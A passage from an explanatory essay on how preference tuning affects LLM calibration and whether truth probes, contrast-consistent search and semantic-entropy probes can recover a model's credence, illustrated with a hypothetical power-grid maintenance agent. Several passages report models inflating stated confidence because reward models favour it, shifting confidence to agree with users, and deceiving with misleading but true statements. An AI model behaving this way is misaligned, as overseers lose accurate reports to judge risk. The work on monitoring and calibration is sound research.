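Here π₀(y) is the probability of reply y before tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is zero if nothing has changed. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives the optimum:

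π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At the optimum, the tuned probability of a reply is its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the reply is liked. Real training only approaches this optimum.

Suppose β is 1 and the starting model gives three possible answers the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows two ways tuning could change them.

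| Answer | Before tuning | Reward equal to ln π₀ | Reward of 1 for the second answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

If the reward equals the log of the starting probability, tuning squares each probability and rescales the results. This makes the model overconfident, but a temperature correction can fix that. The correction divides every logit by a number T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 2, it takes the square root of each probability and rescales, which restores the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

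The last column is harder to repair. Perhaps raters like how the second answer sounds, so it gets one extra unit of reward. Its weight grows by a factor of about 2.7, and it becomes more probable than the first answer. Changing the temperature moves the three probabilities closer together or further apart but never changes their order, so no temperature restores the original probabilities. A developer could divide out the factor exp(r/β), but would need to know the exact reward for every answer.

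Developers often set β well below 1, which makes mild preferences extreme. Suppose 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the starting model gives both the same probability. The reward model's loss is lowest when A's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than B's. With β = 1, the tuned model would choose A over B 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it would choose A 99.98% of the time. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference collapse and argues that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where tuned models put most of their probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

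### Which stage does the damage?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had tuned to be helpful and harmless. Its output probabilities were badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three different sets of questions. In the formula above, that temperature would be exactly right if the reward for each answer were 1.5β times the log of its starting probability. The success of one temperature on all three sets suggests that the tuning had mostly sharpened the probabilities without reordering them. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature could undo.

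Studies that compare only a base model with a fully tuned one cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference fine-tuning. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured calibration after each stage. They started from LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and tested it on ordinary text, on the names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU.

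The researchers compared two instruction-tuning datasets. Alpaca consists of 52,000 requests and replies that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, and the researchers used 11,000 examples from it. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, especially with Alpaca, and nearly every model got worse with further passes through the data. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the original after one pass, but its calibration deteriorated quickly after that.

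The models may have partly memorised the replies, as the older image classifiers did with their training images. LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a few additional ones, preserved most of the calibration. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca damaged calibration more because its examples are so alike. But the two datasets also differ in who wrote them, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

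They then trained the Alpaca-tuned model on preferences with PPO for three passes, using replies that GPT-4 had ranked. Its calibration error barely changed. They concluded that preference training may do little further harm to the calibration of a model that is already instruction-tuned.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked models to answer common-sense questions and state their confidence from 0 to 10. Two models with only instruction tuning gave a wide range of numbers, while versions of the same models with preference training, one with PPO and one with DPO, gave mostly high ones.

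To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs of replies from a standard test set. They added a line to each reply with a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same reply differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even if the test set marked that reply as the worse of its pair. When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply had the high one, the reward models ranked the worse reply first much more often than they did without the scores.

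The two groups' results disagree partly because Zhu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities, while Leng and colleagues measured numbers that the model wrote down. A reward for confident wording can make a model much more likely to write "9" without changing how it divides its probability among the letters A to D. The damage to the written numbers resembles the last column of the table above, because "9" earns extra reward whether the answer is right or wrong.

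The training also differed. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the preference stage, and they found that LoRA limits the damage instruction tuning does to calibration. They also started from the Alpaca-tuned model, which was already poorly calibrated. Preference training without LoRA, on a better-calibrated starting model, might have visibly damaged the output probabilities too.

Leng and colleagues' explanation, that reward models score replies higher when they state high confidence, is probably incomplete. They also trained models with ordinary PPO on 20,480 prompts that didn't include a request for a confidence score, so a preference for high scores cannot have acted directly on those replies. When asked for their confidence afterwards, these models had higher calibration errors and lower AUROC than the instruction-tuned models they started from. The reward models may also favor a confident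 tone in general, which would have the same effect, but the experiment with added scores doesn't test that.

A newer experiment seems to show that instruction tuning does not cause poor calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model that had already been through post-training. Supervised training on correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning both made calibration worse. The DPO runs used the correct label as the chosen reply and, in the multiple-choice tasks, a random wrong label as the rejected one. They also used a low β of 0.05, which favours extreme probabilities.

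This result is compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues because the two experiments used different kinds of supervised training. Both kinds use log loss, but only training on the right answers to many questions directly rewards a model for giving each answer the probability that it is right. Training on Alpaca's replies rewards a model for sounding like Alpaca, which usually replies assertively however uncertain the answer is.

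### Training the calibration back in

Xiao and colleagues used this property of log loss to repair the calibration of four preference-tuned models. They fine-tuned the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, medical entrance exams and elementary science, penalising each model by the negative log of the probability it gave to the correct letter. For comparison, they fitted a temperature to each model. The table shows the ECE of the probability given to the most likely letter, first on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and then on 2,000 science questions from a new source.

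| Model | Same sources: no repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning | New source: no repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

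Adjusting the temperature helped all four models on familiar questions. On the new source, it worked well for Vicuna but hardly at all for Olmo, so the 2022 finding that one temperature works for several tests does not hold for every model. Fine-tuning gave lower errors in most cases and slightly improved accuracy. GPT-4 judged the repaired model's general replies better than the original's in 46% to 62% of comparisons, so the repair doesn't seem to have made the models worse assistants.

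Whether fine-tuning does better than temperature depends on which probabilities are scored. Xiao and colleagues also computed an error over all four letters, including the three that the model considered less likely. By this measure, temperature did better for all four models on familiar questions, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four on the new source. The electricity company would care more about this measure, because a wide blackout is an unlikely answer for a safe update.

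Xiao and colleagues describe poor calibration after preference tuning as universal, but they chose these four models partly for their poor calibration and left out Meta's official version of Llama-3.1-8B, which did reasonably well in their tests. When they trained a model only to reduce calibration error, with no term for correct answers, it ended up guessing at random, with 25% accuracy and a calibration error near zero.

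Leng and colleagues tried to repair the reward instead. In one method, they trained the reward model further so that it prefers a high confidence score after a chosen reply and a low score after a rejected one. With Llama3-8B on school mathematics, this reduced the ECE by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

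r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the reply without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one unit above average gains 0.8 if the model states 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it states 0.1. This encourages high confidence in good replies, but it isn't a proper score. The bonus grows in a straight line with s, so a model that expects to score even slightly above average earns the most by stating 1. Both methods also depend on the reward model's judgement of quality, which is not the same as whether the answer is true.

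### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers now also train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Like counting correct guesses, this is not a proper score, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on small decision-making models, therefore predicts that this kind of reward makes models overconfident.

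Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to the reward. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q, and it earns

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, and its value is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

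Log loss would not work here, although it is also proper. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A model could earn more, 0, by giving an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. The Brier term avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They used 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often had reason to be unsure. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with the usual reward and to 62% with the Brier term. The table compares confidence readings on these questions and on six other sets that the models had not trained on.

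| Reading | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, probability of answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| With Brier term, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the usual reward seems to have given a confidence near 100% for every answer. A model that always gives 100% and is right 63% of the time has an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5, exactly as in the second row. The same calculation matches the results on the other sets, where its accuracy was 54%. Its ECE on the training task was lower than the base model's mainly because it got more answers right.

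The third row shows that the output probabilities still contained useful information. They ranked right and wrong answers slightly better on the training task than the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier term did, but worse on the other sets, and their values were far too high on both. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while it reasons. It then copies that answer from its own text, so the output probability mostly measures how sure it is of what to copy. The maintenance agent also reasons before it acts, so the company would face the same problem if it read the probability of "No" after a long chain of reasoning.

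An ECE of 0.21 on the other sets is much better than 0.46, but still large. In mathematics, the error also fell, from 0.26 to 0.10, on the kinds of problems used in training. The later *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

None of these methods gives a strong incentive to get very small probabilities right. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.01 and the model states 0.001. The expected Brier penalty is (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, so training would hardly correct the error. The log-loss penalty is about 0.014, roughly 170 times as large. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests a possible solution. Its reward is an average over hypothetical users with different confidence thresholds, who accept an answer only if the model's confidence is above their threshold.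 Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier reward above, and other weightings are also proper as long as every threshold has some weight. A developer could put most of the weight near the threshold that matters, although the model would still need examples of rare events.

### What the agent's "No" would mean

Suppose the maintenance agent has a credence of 0.05 that its firmware update will cause a wide blackout, and that before tuning its output probability of "Yes" was also 0.05. Developers now reward it with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β = 0.1. "No" is right in 95% of such cases, so it earns 0.9 more than "Yes" on average. By the formula for the tuned model, the odds of "Yes" become

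(0.05/0.95) · exp(−0.9/0.1) ≈ 0.0000065

The company's threshold is 0.001. The agent's credence is 50 times the threshold, which should block the update, but its output probability is about 150 times below the threshold, so the company would approve it. The agent isn't lying. An engineer who thinks a blackout is unlikely will also say "no" every time if they have to answer yes or no.

A different reward would produce a different output probability for the same credence. Suppose the credence in a blackout is 5%, and the penalty is 100 for a missed blackout and 1 for a false alarm. The average penalty is then 5 for "No" and 0.95 for "Yes", so the tuned agent would answer "Yes" almost every time. After tuning, the probability of an answer depends on the consequences of giving it as well as on the model's credence.

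With the simple reward of 1 or 0, the company could in theory infer the agent's credence from its output probability, because the output probability still rises with the credence. A credence of 0.001 would correspond to an output probability of about 0.00000005, which the company could use as its threshold. But this works only if training has reached the optimum and the company knows the reward exactly. Neither condition holds with a learned reward model, which may also favour a reassuring tone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that RLHF can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. An agent whose manager has called the update routine might say "No" more readily for that reason alone.

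Asking for a percentage avoids some of these problems because the answer can then express a degree of belief. But the output probability then no longer measures the credence. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a version of the Brier score for training models to write down their confidence, and proves that this score is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to the true chance of being right. A perfectly trained agent with a credence of 0.05 would therefore write "5%" with an output probability of 1. The company would have to read the number in the text, and its accuracy would depend on the questions and rewards used to train the agent.

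The company could also use the model from before preference tuning, if the developer has kept it and will share it. Xiao and colleagues note that often only the tuned version is available. The tuned model is also the one that will push the update, and the earlier model may know less about the grid if later training included work on power systems. The remaining option is to read the probability from the tuned agent's hidden states, which may still encode it even though the output no longer shows it.

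## Do truth probes find what a model takes to be true?

A truth probe is a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. If one worked on the maintenance agent, the electricity company could feed the agent the sentence "this update will cause a wide blackout" and get a number without relying on the agent's answer. But most of the experiments use facts with known answers, such as which country a city is in.

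### From labelled statements to a direction

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, on several topics.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record the hidden state h at its last token, in one layer.
3. Fit the probe's weights w and constant b to the labels.
4. Test the probe on a topic that the training statements left out.

If p is the probability of "true" that a linear probe returns, its log-odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus the constant:

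ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·h + b

The weights w form a vector with as many entries as h, so they define a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving h along that direction raises the log-odds of "true" at a constant rate, which is why researchers call it a truth direction.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used this method with a small neural network in place of the linear formula. They wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly by filling templates from reference tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and they could make it false by swapping in a number from another row. They trained the network on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic. The table shows the network's accuracy at the best of five layers in two early open models, and the accuracy of one of those models when asked directly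 after three worked examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Topic | OPT-6.7B, asked directly | OPT-6.7B, probe | Llama-2-7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 54% | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 48% | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 57% | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 55% | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 52% | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 54% | 71% | 83% |

The hidden states evidently held information that OPT's answers did not show. But the probe's scores were too high when Azaria and Mitchell tested it on 245 sentences that OPT had written. About half the sentences were true, but the probe classified roughly 70% of the 245 as true. With the layer that did best on these sentences, its accuracy was 64%, although its AUROC was 0.76. After they used some of the sentences to raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The probe could still partly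 rank sentences by truth, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same probability of truth as in training.

### Why the word "not" broke early probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on LLaMA-30B and found that it failed in very basic ways. A probe trained on affirmative statements did not generalize to negated statements of the same kind. Azaria and Mitchell's own examples could not have exposed this problem. Their probe gave low scores to "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", but both statements are false, so a probe that gave every negated statement a low score would have done just as well.

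Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest how this can happen. A model may represent how closely two things are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are, separately from whether a statement about them is true. In affirmative statements the two features go together. Suppose each takes the value 1 or −1, and compare a probe that reads truth, one that reads association and one that averages them:

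| Statement | Truth | Association | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | 0 |

On the first two rows all three probes are always right, and nothing in the training data favours one over another. On the last two rows the association probe is always wrong, and the averaging probe outputs 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Output probabilities have the same weakness. In Llama-2-70B, the log probability of statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but the correlation was −0.63 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country was still France.

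The obvious fix is to train on statements together with their opposites, since only the truth probe fits all four rows. Marks and Tegmark found that this improved accuracy on other datasets. For probes trained on statements about cities, most of the gain was on negated statements about a different topic.

Model size also mattered. In Llama-2-7B, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion-parameter version, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter version, both kinds of comparison separated along the same direction. Probes trained only on both kinds of comparison labelled Spanish–English word translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models. A false comparison such as "sixty-one is larger than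 seventy-four" seems to have little in common with a wrong translation except that both are false.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the models use these directions. The simplest of their probes, the mass-mean probe, takes the average hidden state of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

*The Geometry of Truth* tests whether a probe's direction affects what a model treats as true by adding it to the hidden states of false statements and measuring how the model completes "This statement is:". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements scored 0.85 when computed from statements about cities and their negations. A logistic-regression probe trained on the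 same statements classified about equally well but scored only 0.33. Logistic regression looks for the best dividing line, which may tilt its direction away from the truth feature to avoid interference from other features. A probe can therefore classify well even if the model hardly uses its direction.

Marks and Tegmark also built a θ from text that had nothing to do with facts and varied only in how probable its last word was. It scored 0.70 in the same test, even though the probe based on it was poor at classifying true and false statements. This result fits less well than the others, and they could not explain it. They also concede Levinstein and Herrmann's point that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A truth probe may therefore share a weakness of output probabilities and reflect what engineers believe about an update.

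*Truth is Universal* (2024) answers the negation objection more directly. Its method fits one direction for truth and another for polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated, to keep the effect of "not" out of the truth direction. It reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. This evidence suggests that earlier probes failed on negated statements because of their particular training sets, not because models lack a general representation of truth. The smallest models may still lack one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which uses the same statements, concludes that Llama-2-7B represents truth differently in different domains.

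### Contrast-consistent search

All of these probes learn from labels, and people can only label what they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should sum to 1.

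The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. The hidden states of the two texts differ in an uninteresting way, because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe p to minimise

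L = (1/n) Σᵢ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min[p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)]² }

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. It would also be zero for a probe that always returns 0.5, so the second term penalises that. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "yes". Burns and colleagues chose the reading that gave the higher accuracy, which uses a little information from the labels, though they also describe a way to avoid this.

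"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe trained without labels, on six models and ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. Across the five models that had not been trained on most of these datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Picking the answer the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. CCS reached only 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that reads text only from left to right, as current chatbots do.

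Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each new one. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the output accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's outputs had begun to repeat the pattern of wrong answers, but its hidden states still contained information about the right ones.

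Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has no special connection with truth. For any feature f that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can set p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f. The first term is then [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0, and the second is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that reports whether a question has an even number of letters therefore has a loss of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may not be able to express such a feature and that training may not find it, so they ran experiments to see which features training does find.

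In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, was asked to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. When the prompt described only Alice's general habits of judgement, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions where it differed from the truth.

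Plots of the hidden states showed that the real sentiment of the review was still there, but less prominent than the distraction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the failure to an unstated assumption in CCS. CCS subtracts the averages, which removes the most prominent difference within each pair, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. For the maintenance agent, that difference could easily be whether the manager who ordered the update called it routine.

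Labels avoid this trap, because a probe that learned "Banana" would score badly in training. But they bring back the original limitation, and the company has almost no labels for wide blackouts.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises three practices in truth probing. First, probes with two classes classify every statement as true or false, even when its subject was absent from the model's training data. Second, researchers treat the dataset's labels as the model's own knowledge, although the training data may not have mentioned, for example, the city of Bissau. Third, probes read only the last token of a statement, although the relevant information may appear earlier and fade by the end.

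The paper uses thresholds to sort statements into true, false and "neither". A statement is true for the model if its probability, given what the model has learned, is at least ζ, and false if the probability of its negation is at least ξ. Otherwise it is "neither". Since nobody can list what a model has not learned, the paper's examples of "neither" use invented names for things that don't exist, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

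Their probe is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It treats a statement as a bag of hidden states, one per token, of which only a few carry information about truth. Training first finds the most informative tokens in the bags of one class. It then relabels the individual tokens, allowing a positive label only in the part that makes the statement true or false, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Finally it fits a linear classifier to the relabelled tokens. Doing this for each class gives three scores g, which a softmax turns into probabilities:

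p(k) = exp(α_k g_k + β_k) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ gⱼ + βⱼ), where k is true, false or neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared sAwMIL with older methods on 16 open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The two-class probes frequently classified statements about invented cities and drugs as true or false with confidence, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. They also lost accuracy on topics they had not been trained on, while sAwMIL transferred best. When asked directly, many of the models gave one answer too often. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, overused "false".

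The directions for "true" and "false" were almost fully separate, rather than opposite. Their effective rank, a measure that would be near 1 if they lay on a single line and 2 if they were fully separate, was 1.93 for sAwMIL. This is a problem for reading a credence as a position on a line from "false" to "true", because the models' uncertainty may lie off that line.

Every "neither" statement used for the three-class probe contains made-up words, so the probe could learn to recognise strange names. If it did, we would learn little from it about uncertain claims in familiar language. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation, and suggest using events from after a model's training or texts that reflect people's uncertainty.

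They also add conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of labels instead of one. It guarantees that the set contains the right label, meaning the one people assigned, with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee holds only on average over statements like those used for calibration, so a guarantee calibrated on statements about cities does not carry over to statements about firmware updates.

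### New wording and new problems

Transferring to new topics is a mild test for a probe if the new sentences look like the ones it was trained on. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that Azaria and Mitchell's probe generalised poorly to facts written by a model rather than from templates. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on transformed versions of the same statements. It judged how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. It concluded that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. A plan for a new controller is likely to be even less familiar than those transformed statements.

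Results on logical arguments are better. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from valid ones by a single change of meaning. The model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on forms of argument it had not been trained on. A baseline using word overlap reached only 0.76.

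Most of this information was also in the output. The difference between the logits of "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89, but the model was so biased towards "YES" that its logit was always the higher of the two. Correcting the bias with a single number raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe had an AUROC of 0.99 and the logit difference 0.98. A truth probe may therefore add little to careful use of the output logits, at least when the answer is a single word.

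Villuri and colleagues then gave the model a problem that it often could not solve. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and a statement gives its final position. The probe had an AUROC of 0.70 on short paths and 0.58, not far above chance, on long ones. Predicting whether an update will black out the power grid is more like following a long path than recalling where Riga is. The agent has to work out the consequences before a probe can find the answer, so the company might have to probe it after a long stretch of reasoning rather than when it first meets the question.

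The company also has to choose which statement to probe. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. If the agent truthfully reports that "the update passed every laboratory test", a probe for falsehoods has nothing to detect, however dangerous the update is. The company should therefore probe the statement about the blackout itself.

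### From settled facts to a forecast

That statement is about a possible future blackout, whereas the datasets contain statements about settled facts, such as Riga being in Latvia. A model that has learned this fact should assign it a probability close to 1, not 0.95. The blackout could have any probability, and the company needs to tell 0.0005 from 0.005. A probe could sort true statements about settled facts from false ones perfectly and still be unable to tell those two probabilities apart.

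Suppose that known falsehoods sit at −1 along a truth direction and known truths at 1. A probe with log-odds of 5u, where u is the position, gives the truths a probability of 0.993, and a probe with log-odds of 10u gives them 0.99995. Both classify every training statement correctly. Now suppose that the blackout claim sits at −0.9. The first probe returns 0.011 and the second 0.00012, so at the company's threshold of 0.001 the first would block the update and the second would allow it. The training data contain no uncertain claims that could show which slope is right. The log loss on the training statements keeps falling as the curve gets steeper, so the slope would grow without limit if the researchers did not stop training or penalise large weights. The mass-mean probe's slope is just as arbitrary, since it depends on the distance between two averages.

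CCS has the same difficulty because of its loss. When a probe's two probabilities sum to 1, the loss on a claim with probability c is min(c, 1 − c)². A forecast of 0.3 therefore has a loss of 0.09 and a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0, however uncertain the model actually is.

Training a probe on a dataset in which half the statements are true adds a further distortion. If a probe is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless updates, but only one real update in 10,000 causes a wide blackout, the standard correction multiplies the odds by about 1/10,000. A reading of 0.9 becomes roughly 0.0009. This correction is right only if the reading reflects the evidence in the plan and not how rare blackouts are. If the reading reflects a credence in which the agent has already accounted for that rarity, the correction counts it twice. The reading alone does not show which case applies. Savcisens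 and Eliassi-Rad describe a related ambiguity in two-class probes, where 0.5 can mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot classify the input.

Some evidence suggests that probe readings can behave like degrees of belief. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) applied calibrated sAwMIL probes to 12 models of up to 72 billion parameters and treated the probability of the "true" class as the strength of a belief. They took separate readings for a statement P, a statement x and the conditional "Given x, P", then calculated how much the numbers would have to change to obey the laws of probability. The typical change was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the topic. Readings that only reflected the labels would be less likely to fit together so well. Still, the statements were again about cities,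 medicines and word meanings, and even a change of 0.015 is 15 times the company's threshold.

The conditional form is useful because the company's question is itself a conditional: if the agent pushes the update, will a wide blackout follow? In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, a conditional with a false first part is neither true nor false. This has a consequence for the reading. Suppose the agent expects the company to stop the update and gives it only a 1% chance of going out, with a 5% chance of a blackout if it does. The probabilities for the conditional are then:

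- true: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005
- false: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095
- neither: 0.99

The probability of "true" is below the threshold, although the relevant credence is 0.05. To recover that credence, the company has to divide the probability of "true" by the sum of the probabilities of "true" and "false". Dies and colleagues leave this step out of their main measure, because they want doubt about x to count against a belief, but they include it in a second measure. A guardrail would need the division, and it would need both probabilities to be accurate even though they are small.

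Claims whose probability can be calculated would test grading more directly. A fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six once, 1/36 twice in a row, and 1/1,296, or about 0.0008, four times in a row. If a truth direction grades uncertain claims, its readings should fall from "the next roll will be a six" to "the next four rolls will all be sixes" and come close to these probabilities. The same should hold for claims about cards or lottery tickets. A probe that only sorts claims into true and false would group most of them together as false.

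## What do semantic-entropy probes measure?

Truth probes usually need statements that people have labelled true or false, and the electricity company has almost none about wide blackouts. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe without such labels. They asked a model the same question several times, measured how much its answers differed in meaning, and trained the probe to predict that variation from a single hidden state.

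The method relies on the tendency of models to give the same answer repeatedly when they have learned a fact and different answers when they haven't. If asked repeatedly for the capital of France, a model that has learned it will answer "Paris" every time, while one that hasn't might answer "Naples", then "Rome", then "Berlin".

### Measuring how much ten answers differ

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 as a measure of this variation. Kossen and colleagues computed it in three steps:

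1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether one answer entails another, which means that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Treat the share of answers in each group k as its probability pₖ, and compute the entropy H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. "A relay in the north will fail" entails "a relay will fail", but the reverse doesn't hold because the second answer doesn't say where the relay is, so the two go in different groups.

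Suppose the company asks the maintenance agent which controllers will restart last after the firmware update. The ten answers use different words but have only three meanings:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The northern controllers | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| The coastal controllers | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| All restart together | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

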